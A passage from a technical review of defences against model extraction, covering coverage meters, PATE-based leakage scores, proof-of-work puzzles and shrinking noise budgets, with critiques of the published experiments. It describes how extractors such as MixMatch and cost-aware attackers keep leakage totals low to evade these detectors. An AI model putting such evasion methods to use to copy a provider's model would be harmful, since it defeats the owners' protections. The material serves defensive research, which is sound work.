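Each recorded query thus adds the area of a circle of radius r × s(z), as a share of the area of the disc of radius d. Chen and colleagues set r to 0.005 and the threshold for the total to 0.2. If d were 0.1, each recorded query would add between 0.0006 and 0.0021, and the total would reach the threshold after about 95 to 320 recorded queries in the same class. The radius r has a similar role to the number of buckets in B4B. When Chen and colleagues increased r, the monitor recorded fewer queries and reached the threshold sooner.

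They justify the weighting with an experiment on handwritten digits. They sorted the training images of each class by distance from the centre, divided them into four equal bands, and trained each classifier on 500 images per class from a single band. The classifiers trained on the outermost images were clearly less accurate than those trained on the innermost.

This seems to conflict with the finding from active learning that queries near a decision boundary are the most informative, but both can be true at different stages of copying a model. Typical examples are probably the best start for a client with no copy, while boundary queries help a client with a rough copy correct it. QUEEN's total leaves out boundary queries because they tend to lie outside the disc, though the system does alter the answers to all such queries.

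In the main test, an extractor sent 50,000 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A copy trained directly on QUEEN's answers had 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing, compared with 87.4% for a copy of the unprotected model. But an extractor who first estimated the original answers from the altered ones got a copy with 84.2% accuracy. QUEEN also reduced the classifier's own accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%. These results depend on both how QUEEN measures sensitivity and how it falsifies answers.

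Chen and colleagues did not report how often an honest client's total would pass the threshold. It might happen often, because typical inputs score highest and most clients send typical inputs. Someone who uses an animal classifier to sort ordinary animal photographs could fill the disc of every class.

### Anchors for object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu et al., 2024) argues that coverage suits these models particularly well. A detector returns little of use for images that don't resemble its training data, so an extractor has to send realistic images with as many kinds of object as possible.

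Their system replaces buckets with anchors, which are embeddings of examples from the training data. The provider goes through the training data and adds an example to the anchors if it is not too similar to any anchor chosen so far. This produced about 20,000 anchors. An anchor counts as covered once an object in one of the account's queries is similar enough to it. With Cᵢ = 1 for a covered anchor and 0 for any other, the coverage after n queries and its growth rate are

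Cov = Σ Cᵢ / (number of anchors), and v = Cov / n.

(The printed formula for Cᵢ swaps the 0 and the 1, apparently by mistake.) When v exceeds a threshold, the system treats the account as suspicious and shifts the boxes around large objects in its answers to that account. An extractor who uses a half-finished copy to choose further queries should then start sending fewer large objects, whereas an honest client has no reason to. If the share of large objects in the account's queries falls far enough, the provider blocks the account.

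Li and colleagues tested this on everyday, driving and aerial images with four types of detector. Each test simulated 8 extractors and 20 honest clients.

| Test | Accounts classified correctly | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 79–96% | 5–25% |
| Coverage and the check on large objects | 86–100% | 0–10% |
| The same, with extractors that limit their coverage growth (everyday and driving images only) | 71–93% | 0–10% |

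When the full system identified an extractor, the copy was still poor, scoring between 0.04 and 0.09 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. But the system's overall accuracy in classifying accounts can hide missed extractors. For one detector on everyday images, the system classified 24 of the 28 accounts correctly and flagged one honest client, so it must have missed three of the eight extractors.

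The growth rate is useful for early detection, but it doesn't measure leakage. Suppose one account has covered 500 anchors with 1,000 queries, and another has covered 10,000 with 100,000 queries. The second has covered 20 times as much of the model, but its growth rate is only a fifth of the first's. Dividing by n assumes that every query is a serious attempt to learn something, and uninformative queries lower the rate without removing anything the client has learned. The last row of the table shows what happens when this assumption is broken.

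### Whether honest clients stay in a small region

Using coverage to enforce a budget depends on honest clients reaching less of the embedding space than extractors do. The evidence for this comes from public data sets that stand in for clients. Dubiński and colleagues assumed that an encoder's training data is much more diverse than any one client's task, so they represented honest clients with data sets of ten classes each, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

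Harder tasks fill more buckets. ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds covered more of the embedding space than CIFAR-10 did, but less than all of ImageNet. Since all the pictures showed dogs, a client with one coherent task can still cover a good deal. A firm indexing an entire photo library would presumably cover much more.

Coverage also depends on the model. On an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Dubiński and colleagues found that clothing images and house numbers filled fewer buckets than CIFAR-10 itself, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and STL-10. Yet STL-10 was one of the data sets they used to represent honest clients of the ImageNet encoders. The same client could therefore cover little of a general model's embedding space but much of a specialised model's, and a coverage limit tuned on one model is a poor guide to the right limit for another.

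Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate client may query many communities, but they expect this to be rare because tasks such as targeted advertising usually concern one group of people. That is plausible for a social network, but less so for a general-purpose model, which is marketed for all kinds of tasks.

### Extracting one ability

The second half of the premise, that extractors range widely, holds for someone who wants to copy the whole model. But an extractor who wants only one ability can send queries about that ability alone, and may cover no more of the embedding space than an honest client with a similar task. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude were mainly after coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, which are a limited part of what the model can do.

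None of the experiments with B4B included an extractor of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which ImageNet queries produced better copies than CIFAR-10 queries, but that work judged the copies on a variety of tasks. Xu and colleagues found that an extractor who sampled nodes from the whole graph built a better copy in every setting than one who sampled similar nodes. They too tested the copies on the whole graph, which favours broad queries. Queries from a single community might well work better for copying the model's behaviour on that community.

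Khilar used real chat logs to simulate extraction campaigns in which 50 accounts sent prompts from a narrow cluster of users' requests. The monitors that examine each account separately caught none of the campaigns.

A narrow extractor arguably does less damage if the provider mainly wants to protect the model's breadth, since the rest of the model stays private. But if one ability accounts for most of the model's commercial value, an extractor that covers perhaps 10% of the embedding space could copy that ability and take away the customers who pay for it.

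A provider could also keep a separate total for each region, as QUEEN does for each class. An account that concentrated its queries on one region would then reach the threshold for that region, even if it sent few queries elsewhere. But so would an honest client with a large task in that region.

### When the buckets are full

Coverage can also stop rising while a client is still learning. Dubiński and colleagues observed that the share of filled buckets levels off as queries accumulate. This is partly intended, since repeated and similar queries should add little to a client's total. But a bucket is a large region, so different queries can fall in the same one. A client who sends 50,000 queries and fills 30% of the buckets has sent about 40 queries per filled bucket. Only the first in each raised the coverage, so the meter misses anything the client learned from the rest.

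Those later answers can be valuable. When Dubiński and colleagues copied the DINO encoder without any defence, increasing ImageNet queries from 50,000 to 100,000 raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.9% to 75.1%. The gain was smaller for SimSiam, from 65.2% to 68.1%, and accuracy on two other tasks fell slightly, so more answers don't always help. QUEEN's total seems to level off as well. Chen and colleagues found that raising the threshold above 0.5 made no difference against an extractor with 50,000 queries, presumably because no class total got that high.

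The threshold model from active learning is a simple case in which a client keeps learning while coverage stays the same. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal buckets, and the model switches from negative to positive at 0.34. A client who keeps halving the remaining interval asks about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, which covers three buckets and narrows the interval to a width of 0.125. The next seven queries all fall between 0.3 and 0.4, in a bucket that is already covered. They shrink the interval to less than 0.001, over 100 times narrower, while coverage stays at 30%. Smaller buckets would register more of these queries, but shrinking them brings the meter closer to counting queries.

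## Scoring each answer by how much it reveals

Unlike coverage, an account's total score doesn't level off, because every answer adds to it. The provider has to decide how much each answer should add. Dziedzic and colleagues took their score from differential privacy, which studies how to keep the individual records in a data set confidential.

### Differential privacy and PATE

A model trained on medical records can contain traces of individual patients. Differential privacy limits those traces. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and a randomised procedure M that produces some result from the data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

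Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether that patient was in the data. If ε is 2, the factor can reach 7.4. δ is a small probability that the limit fails.

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) proposed Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. The data's owner splits the records into non-overlapping parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label for each query. The owner adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A "student" model learns from a fixed number of these labels, and the owner publishes the student instead of the teachers.

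Each record belongs to only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote. If 240 teachers vote for one label and 10 for another, a single vote is unlikely to change the result, but it might if the vote is nearly tied. An answer therefore reveals more about individual records when the teachers disagree. Assuming the worst case for every answer gave an ε of about 26 for 1,000 labels of photographed house numbers. When Papernot and colleagues took the teachers' agreement into account, ε fell to 8.19.

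### Turning votes into a cost

Dziedzic and colleagues use a later version of PATE, from Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, which draws the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the winning label has n* votes and each other label i has nᵢ votes. The probability that the noise changes the winner is at most

q = ½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ), over all other labels i,

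where erfc is again the complementary error function. For a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers and set σ to 10. Three possible votes show how q behaves:

| Vote | Calculation | q |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 10 | ½ erfc(11.5) | about 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 140 to 110 | ½ erfc(1.5) | 0.017 |
| 130 to 120 | ½ erfc(0.5) | 0.24 |

The next step converts q into a cost. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant with an adjustable parameter λ, in which the costs of successive answers simply add up. An answer's cost falls towards zero as q does and never exceeds λ/σ². To turn a cost into an ordinary ε, the provider adds ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) and picks the λ that gives the smallest result. One answer can therefore cost at most

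min over λ of [λ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1)].

With σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the value that Papernot and colleagues used for MNIST, this ceiling is about 0.69.

The totals that Dziedzic and colleagues report appear to be sums of a separate ε for each answer. In their MNIST test, an attack that sent almost random images had an average ε of 0.70 per answer, which is about the maximum. Adding the Rényi privacy losses first and converting the sum to ε once would give at most about 170 for 10,000 answers, but the reported totals run into the thousands. Converting each answer separately also makes every answer add to the total, even if all the teachers agree, so part of the total is just a count of queries.

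### Why the total guarantees nothing

PATE's guarantee depends on adding noise to the answers, but Dziedzic and colleagues use the teachers only to calculate each answer's score and send the client the original model's answer unchanged. If one extra training record flipped the model's label for a photograph from "cat" to "dog", the probability of "dog" would go from 0 to 1, and no finite ε allows that change when δ is small. The total score is therefore a heuristic that uses the arithmetic of differential privacy without its guarantee. Even with the noise, an ε in the thousands would place no practical limit on what a client could infer.

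The score also measures the wrong thing for this purpose. PATE's score measures how much an answer reveals about the training records, whereas an extractor wants the model's function. *How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?* (2022), a post on the research group's cleverhans blog, nevertheless presents it as a measure of the information each answer leaks about the model. If the teachers agreed on the labels of the three inputs that are enough to recover a two-feature logistic regression, the account's total would be close to the minimum for three answers, even though the client had the whole model. *Model Privacy* (2025), a statistical theory by Wang and colleagues, instead measures extraction by how closely the client can reconstruct the function. That is nearer to what a provider wants to know, but it depends on how the client learns, which the provider can't see.

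Answers that reveal more may even be less useful to an extractor. Answers reveal more when the teachers disagree, and Papernot and colleagues point out that the winning label is then more likely to be wrong, so these answers are often bad for training. They built a version of PATE that declines to answer such queries. On house numbers, a student trained with this version reached 91.6% accuracy from 3,098 answers with an ε of 4.96, while a student trained with the older version reached 90.7% from 1,000 answers with an ε of 8.19. Some of the reduction in ε came from a change in the noise rather than from declining queries.

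Dziedzic and colleagues compare the extractor's copy to the student, citing the 2016 results in which students became more accurate as the privacy loss, ε, rose. On house numbers, going from 500 to 1,000 answers raised the student's accuracy from 82.7% to 90.7% and ε from 5.04 to 8.19. Privacy loss and learning therefore rise together when a client sends more queries of the same kind, but the query count rises too. To be useful, a score also has to be comparable across different kinds of queries.

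### What each attack paid and learned

To make that comparison, Dziedzic and colleagues simulated a standard client and several extractors. The standard client sent random in-distribution images, meaning ones like those the model was built for, and the researchers trained a copy on its answers too. An attack called Knockoff sent photographs from an unrelated collection. A data-free attack used no photographs and instead generated images with a neural network, looking for ones on which the copy and the original disagreed. MixMatch sent in-distribution images, like the standard client, but trained its copy with a different method.

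| Model | Client | Answers | Total cost | Cost per answer | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Standard | 10,000 | 2,576 | 0.26 | 98.4% |
| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 2,047 | 0.26 | 99.5% |
| | Knockoff | 10,000 | 5,301 | 0.53 | 98.7% |
| | Data-free | 2 million | 1.39 million | 0.70 | 95.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Standard | 24,000 | 7,918 | 0.33 | 95.6% |
| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 2,629 | 0.33 | 97.2% |
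| | Knockoff | 24,000 | 15,656 | 0.65 | 92.5% |
| | Data-free | 2 million | 1.52 million | 0.76 | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Standard | 9,000 | 25,147 | 2.79 | 65.7% |
| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 22,378 | 2.80 | 91.7% |
| | Knockoff | 9,000 | 29,584 | 3.29 | 64.0% |
| | Data-free | 20 million | 71.4 million | 3.57 | 87.2% |

Knockoff's total score was twice the standard client's on both MNIST and SVHN. Its copy was almost as good as the standard client's on MNIST and worse on SVHN. The score evidently responds to unfamiliar images, which make the teachers disagree. Another attack, which started from 150 real digits and altered them slightly, had a total score of 2,422 on MNIST, a little below the standard client's, and its copy was only 81.4% accurate.

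The score barely distinguished clients on CIFAR-10. Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 teachers and set σ to 2, which caps the score at about 3.6 per answer if δ is again 10⁻⁵. The standard client already scored 2.79 per answer. If the teachers shared the 50,000 training images equally, each had only 1,000, so they probably disagreed often about ordinary photographs too. A client's total was therefore close to three times its number of queries.

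### MixMatch and the client with suitable images

The MixMatch results are the strongest evidence against treating the total as a measure of progress towards a copy. *MixMatch* (2019) introduced a semi-supervised method, which learns from a small set of labelled examples and a set of unlabelled ones. The current model predicts labels for several flipped or cropped versions of each unlabelled image. The method averages these predictions and sharpens the average, so that the most likely label gets more of the probability. It then blends pairs of images and their labels, and trains the model on the blends.

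With 250 labelled house numbers and a large unlabelled collection, this gave an error rate of 2.22%, compared with 1.71% when every label was used. Jagielski and colleagues turned the method into an extraction attack by using the original model's answers as labels. Besides the house-number model described earlier, they copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate. With 250 answers, the copy was 87.98% accurate, and with 4,000 its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the original's.

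In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiment, the MixMatch extractor built a 91.7% accurate copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier from answers with a total score of 22,378. The standard client's answers totaled 25,147 and produced a copy that was only 65.7% accurate. A limit of 24,000 would have stopped the standard client and let the extractor finish. On all three models, MixMatch produced the best copy in the table and had the lowest total score.

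Both clients' answers had nearly the same score per answer because both clients sent random in-distribution images. The extractor's total was lower only because it sent fewer of them. Equal scores are reasonable as a measure of what the clients received, since the standard client's answers were presumably about as useful and might have produced a similar copy with the same training method and unlabelled images. But the score fails as an estimate of how good a copy an account's answers allow, because Knockoff scored higher than either client and its copy was only 64.0% accurate.

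The size of the gap, 26 percentage points, owes something to the set-up. The MixMatch copy used a different network design, and the standard client's result was rather poor for 9,000 labels. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) compared MixMatch with ordinary training at equal numbers of answers on CIFAR-10, and measured how often each copy agreed with the original:

| Answers | Ordinary training | MixMatch |
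|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49.5% | 79.2% |
| 4,096 | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| Full query budget | 92.9% | 92.0% |

The advantage is large when answers are few and disappears when the extractor can label everything.

The number of unlabelled images also matters. Dziedzic and colleagues gave their extractor only as many unlabelled images as it had answers. With 250 of each, its CIFAR-10 copy was 70.4% accurate, well below the 87.98% that Jagielski and colleagues achieved with a much larger unlabelled set. It is unclear where Dziedzic and colleagues got all their unlabelled images. They write that the images came from the test set, but CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, too few for 8,000 queries and another 8,000 unlabelled images.

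Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge how well MixMatch did, but reply that an extractor may be unable to collect suitable images. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, go further and argue that someone with enough in-distribution data doesn't need to extract a model, because they could train a comparable one by other means. This is convincing for digits and everyday objects, since one person could label 250 photographs in an afternoon. It is less convincing for medical scans, where a company might have thousands of images but need specialists to label them. A provider's answers are most valuable to a client with plenty of inputs but no cheap way to label them, and that client's queries receive ordinary scores.

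### Cheaper scores

PATE is also slow because the provider must train dozens or hundreds of teachers and run them on every query. For a batch of 64 house-number images, Dziedzic and colleagues found that calculating how much the answers revealed raised the server's time from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. They tested three alternatives that don't need teachers.

The entropy and gap scores both use probabilities the model has already computed, so they add no measurable time. The entropy score is high when the model spreads its probability over several labels. The gap score is high when the two most likely labels have similar probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the gap is 0.8. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit and the gap is 0, so the answer scores higher on both measures.

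The remaining alternative, nearest-neighbour PATE, finds the training examples closest to the query in the network's last-layer representation. It uses their correct labels as the votes, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in ordinary PATE.

The next table shows the ratio of Knockoff's total score to that of a standard client who sent the same number of queries. The PATE figures come from separate runs, with somewhat fewer queries on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

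| Score | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour PATE | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Entropy | 116 | 11 | 10 |
| Gap | 76 | 12 | 10 |

The simple scores separated the two clients much better than PATE did, but they understate what a client with suitable images learns even more than PATE does. On SVHN, a MixMatch extractor built a 96.8% copy from 1,000 answers with a total entropy of 36, while the standard client built a 94.7% copy from 25,000 answers with a total of 975. Under nearest-neighbour PATE, 100 answers scoring 0.36 in total were enough for a 98.0% copy of the MNIST classifier, while the standard client's 10,000 answers scored 4.58 and produced a 98.4% copy.

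Dziedzic and colleagues prefer the PATE score for security reasons. A client who receives probabilities can calculate the entropy or gap of each answer, but calculating the PATE score requires the provider's training data. A client who can't predict the score should find it harder to keep the total low.

### Extractors who know about the score

Dziedzic and colleagues tested several extractors who try to keep their totals low. One, called EntropyRev, sends the queries with the lowest entropy, reversing the usual strategy of active learning. With in-distribution images, its total was lower than that of a client who chose at random, but in most cases its copy was worse. With unrelated photographs, it had no advantage under nearest-neighbour PATE. On CIFAR-10, it produced a 70.9% copy with a total of 149, while the ordinary Knockoff attack produced an 87.8% copy with a total of 146.

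WorstCase is a stronger test, because this extractor knows the exact cost of every possible query and sends the cheapest. With in-distribution images the knowledge hardly helped, since their costs were all similar. With unrelated photographs, it reduced the total considerably:

| Nearest-neighbour PATE | Standard client | Knockoff | WorstCase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: total cost (copy's accuracy) | 4.6 (98.4%) | 50 (98.7%) | 34 (95.3%) |
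| SVHN: total cost (copy's accuracy) | 15.3 (94.7%) | 168 (92.5%) | 26.1 (88.3%) |
| CIFAR-10: total cost (copy's accuracy) | 15.9 (89.6%) | 146 (87.8%) | 91.8 (70.5%) |

On SVHN, the informed extractor's total was so close to the standard client's that the defence barely slowed it. Its 25,000 answers took 254 seconds, including the time for the puzzles that the system sets each client, compared with 257 seconds for the standard client and almost three days for Knockoff. The extractor's copy of the model scored 88.3%.

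This result may contain an error. Another attack on the same classifier, with a lower total of 23.0, took 5,121 seconds. The order of the queries might explain the difference, because the puzzles depend on the running total, and an extractor who first sends the queries that add least to it stays near the standard client's total for longer. A real extractor would have to guess in advance how much each query adds. Still, the SVHN row shows that an extractor might keep the total low with photographs of the wrong kind, if it can tell which of them resemble the model's training data.

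Dziedzic and colleagues also tested an extractor that alternated unrelated photographs with a small number of in-distribution images. The answers it received were scored as revealing less than those given to an attack that used only unrelated photographs, yet it built a better copy. It still did worse than a client who sent only in-distribution images.

Most of these extractors gave up some accuracy to lower their scores. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* found a similar tradeoff in 2026 with a detector that compares windows of queries, rather than single answers, with ordinary traffic. The extractor was copying a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. When its queries made up 5% of a window, detection fell from 84% to between 70% and 78% if the extractor chose queries that looked ordinary. Choosing queries this way also lowered the copy's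 accuracy from 76% to 67%. When the extractor's queries made up at least 10% of a window, the detector caught every version of the attack.

The trade-off exists because these extractors start with unsuitable queries and have to give up useful ones to look ordinary. The MixMatch extractor started with ordinary queries, so it didn't have to give up any useful ones.

### Later scores

PATE needs labels for the teachers to vote on, so the score doesn't transfer easily to encoders. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) concluded that the existing defences, including the PATE-based one, were inadequate for these models and hard to adapt. They copied an encoder with 9,000 queries. A classifier built on the copy was 76.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0% for one built on the original.

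For classifiers, several later scores do without the teachers and measure how unfamiliar a query is. *FDINet* (2023) compares the features the network computes for a query with those of its training data, and trains a detector on the differences. Mei and colleagues object to judging queries one at a time, because some honest queries look less like the training data than an extractor's do. Their system keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries. For each class, it compares the average features in the window, and how the features vary together, with those of the training data.

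The window should reduce false alarms caused by a few odd queries. But it drops older queries, so the score can fall after an account returns to ordinary use, even though the client still has the earlier answers. The score therefore works as a detector, not as a running total of leakage. It also relies on honest queries resembling the training data more than an extractor's do, which isn't true for the MixMatch extractor.

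The QUEEN system of Chen and colleagues scores typical queries highest. PATE's teachers would tend to agree on those queries, so PATE would score them low, and the two systems rank queries in roughly opposite order. QUEEN's ranking fits the MixMatch results better, since that extractor used typical images. But the standard client used them too, so reversing the ranking would raise both clients' scores.

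Chen and colleagues also tried to derive a safe budget from learning theory. They argue that a copy's error rate can't fall below E, except with probability δ, if the provider gives true answers to at most

N = ln(2/δ) / (2E²)

sensitive queries. For an error rate of 5% and a δ of 5%, N is 738. The argument rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which shows how many examples are enough to estimate a given model's error rate reliably. It doesn't show that a client with fewer examples must end up with a poor copy. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of the house-number classifier had an error rate of 4.2% after 250 answers.

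## Tightening the budget as leakage accumulates

Tracking leakage protects a model only if the provider acts on the total. Besides the responses already mentioned, such as warnings, delays, higher prices and noise, the provider can refuse to answer. An honest client will notice a delay or a higher price and can complain, but may not notice that the answers have become noisier. Dubiński and colleagues warn that an extractor who sees its waiting time could work out how the provider calculates leakage, and suggest splitting each wait into random shorter ones.

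### Charging in computation

Dziedzic and colleagues leave every answer accurate but require the client's computer to solve a puzzle for each one. They use Hashcash, a type of puzzle also used in Bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the client has to find an ending for it such that a hash function turns the whole string into a number starting with k zero bits. The client can only do this by trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

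The server sets the difficulty in three steps:

1. It predicts the total leakage score of a typical honest client after the same number of queries.
2. It calculates x, the absolute difference between the account's actual total and this prediction.
3. It converts x into a solving time, a^x with a = 1.0075, and picks the number of zero bits that takes about that long.

The time doubles whenever the gap grows by about 93. The next table shows how long each simulated client needed to get all its answers, using the PATE score.

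| Model | Client | Answers | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 83.9 s |
| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 58.9 s | 67.1 s |
| | Knockoff | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 21,283 s |
| | Data-free | 2 million | 14,375 s | 276,904 s |
| SVHN | Standard | 24,000 | 833 s | 859 s |
| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 278 s | 286 s |
| | Knockoff | 24,000 | 833 s | 33,413 s |
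| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s |
| | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s |
| | Knockoff | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s |

On MNIST, the puzzles made the standard client 14% slower and Knockoff 289 times slower. The MixMatch extractor, which built the best copy, was also only 14% slower, because its total stayed close to the prediction.

The printed formula doesn't reproduce these times. Knockoff's final total on MNIST was 2,725 higher than the standard client's, and 1.0075^2725 is about 700 million. If that is in seconds, the last puzzle alone would take 22 years, but all of Knockoff's puzzles together took less than six hours. The experiments presumably used a scaling or upper limit that the paper leaves out.

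The gap also grows as a client sends more queries, even if the client's habits never change. On MNIST, a client whose answers score 10% above average has a gap of about 258 after 10,000 queries and 2,576 after 100,000. The gap is an absolute difference, so a client whose answers score 10% below average gets the same puzzles. If honest clients differ a lot, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest replacing the single prediction with an upper and a lower bound. These bounds would have to widen as queries accumulate.

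Computation is also cheap. Renting one processor for six hours costs about a dollar or less, and a client can divide the search among many machines. The delay may therefore deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a company that wants a valuable model. Dziedzic and colleagues mention an alternative that wastes less energy, in which the client's processor proves that it has sat idle for a set time. This requires processors with special security instructions.

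### Noise that grows with coverage

B4B, the coverage meter for encoders, makes the answers themselves worse. It adds random noise from a normal distribution to each embedding, and the noise's standard deviation σ depends on the account's coverage C:

σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × C/β) − 1).

The provider chooses a coverage β that it considers too high and the noise α that an account should get there. A small λ keeps the noise low until then. Dubiński and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶, α to 1 and β to 0.8, which simplifies the formula to

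σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5 × C) − 1).

The noise grows about tenfold with every 13 percentage points of coverage:

| Coverage | 30% | 50% | 60% | 76% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (σ) | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1 | 32 |

The honest data sets filled less than 30% of the buckets, so their embeddings hardly changed. At a σ of about 0.5, classifiers built on the embeddings did no better than chance (10% accuracy for tasks with ten classes). The paper is inconsistent about this, because in another experiment a constant σ of 10 reduced accuracy by only 15% to just over 40%. Either way, the curve is so steep that most of the damage happens over a narrow range of coverage.

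In the main test, an extractor with a single account copied the SimSiam encoder. Dubiński and colleagues then measured how accurate classifiers built on the copy were:

| Extractor's queries | Defence | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 from ImageNet | None | 65.2% | 64.9% | 63.1% | 88.5% |
| | B4B | 35.7% | 31.5% | 19.7% | 70.0% |
| 100,000 from ImageNet | None | 68.1% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
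| | B4B | 12.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 69.6% |
| 100,000 from LAION-5B | None | 64.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 84.5% |
| | B4B | 41.0% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 72.9% |

Honest clients lost less than one percentage point on every task. On CIFAR-10, for example, their accuracy went from 90.4% to 90.2%.

The fall from 68.1% to 12.0% is the most impressive result, but it assumes an extractor who keeps training on answers that have become useless. The same extractor had a copy that scored 35.7% after 50,000 queries and could have stopped there. The choice of images also matters, since LAION-5B images gave a better copy than ImageNet under B4B, though a slightly worse one without it. Still, every copy was much worse with B4B than without it.

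B4B also depends on clients being unable to average the noise away. A repeated query fills no new bucket, so it doesn't change the account's noise level. If each answer gets fresh noise, the average of 100 answers to one query has a tenth of the noise. At 80% coverage, that would reduce σ from 1 to 0.1, a level at which Dubiński and colleagues measured a loss of under 1%. The provider could generate the noise from the query, so that repeats return the same answer, but slightly altered images would still get different noise.

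The more recent *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds normally distributed noise to a classifier's raw scores and derives a minimum number of times a client must repeat a query to recover the original scores for that input. The provider can then set this minimum by choosing the amount of noise. A meter that ignores repeated queries would miss these attempts to recover the scores.

### Penalising the excess or the total

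A puzzle's difficulty depends on how far an account's total is from the total its query count predicts, whereas B4B's noise depends only on the total.

Suppose an extractor sends ordinary images of digits to the MNIST classifier, and its answers average a score of 0.26, the same as a standard client's. After a million answers, its total is about 260,000, which matches the server's expected total for any account with a million queries. The gap is therefore close to zero, and the puzzles stay easy. Under this rule, the client can keep learning indefinitely as long as it learns at the normal rate.

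Suppose an extractor sends 100 ImageNet photographs a day to an encoder behind B4B. No single day looks unusual. After about 100,000 queries, or nearly three years, the account has filled 80% of the buckets and gets useless answers. Spreading the queries out doesn't help, because B4B never empties a bucket. The extractor avoids the penalty only if its queries stay in a small region of the embedding space.

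A rule that penalises excess leakage is more like a detector of unusual clients than a leakage budget. It spares honest heavy users whose queries are typical, but it also spares extractors with suitable images, who build the best copies. A rule that penalises total leakage can stop those extractors, but it must penalise honest clients with the same total equally.

### A privacy budget that shrinks

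Yan and colleagues also penalise the total, and their system eventually stops serving the account. They designed it after finding that clients could average away the noise in earlier defences, which gave each answer the same privacy budget ε. In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more noise. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested such a defence on a mushroom classifier in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*. The similarity between the copy and the original rose from 61% after 1,000 queries to 88% after 20,000. They proposed sorting queries into random groups with different, unpredictable budgets. Yan and colleagues instead tied the budget to a leakage meter.

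The meter joins each query and its answer into a row u and compares it with the training data D and with Q, the account's earlier queries and answers:

I(u) = corr(D, u) × I_D − corr(Q, u) × I_Q.

Here corr is the correlation between the rows, and I_D and I_Q are the entropies of the two collections. A row scores highly if it resembles the training data but not the account's earlier queries. The meter adds up the scores for each class, divides each total by the information in that class's training data, and weights the classes by their size. The product of a correlation and an entropy is not a standard measure of information, so this score is a heuristic too.

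On the spam classifier described earlier, the meter had passed 60% after 17 rounds of queries, while the surrogate method of Kesarwani and colleagues took 36.

The provider picks a leakage threshold L_t and a total privacy budget ε. When the account's leakage is L, the next answer gets

ε_next = √(p × (L_t − L)), where p = 9ε² / (4L_t³).

In the paper's example, L_t is 10 and ε is 20/3, so p is 0.1. Yan and colleagues applied the rule to an existing defence for yes-no classifiers, which sometimes reverses answers to queries near the decision boundary. Its formula gives these probabilities of a true answer:

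| Leakage so far | ε for the next answer | Probability of a true answer near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 79% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |

At the threshold, an answer near the boundary is a coin toss and reveals nothing.

The formula for p makes the budget run out exactly at the threshold only if each answer adds one unit of leakage. If each adds a tenth of a unit, the first seven answers use up the whole budget while leakage is still below 1. Before each answer, the published algorithm recalculates p from the remaining budget. This makes the budget last longer, but the noise then grows partly with the number of answers, as it would if the system counted queries.

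In tests on four data sets, copies of the model were over 80% accurate when the defense was rounding or constant noise. The new system held their accuracy to between 50% and 60%, close to guessing on a yes-no question. The served model's accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings, so a strict budget made the service noticeably worse. Yan and colleagues concede that their system mainly slows extraction and works less well for models with many input features.

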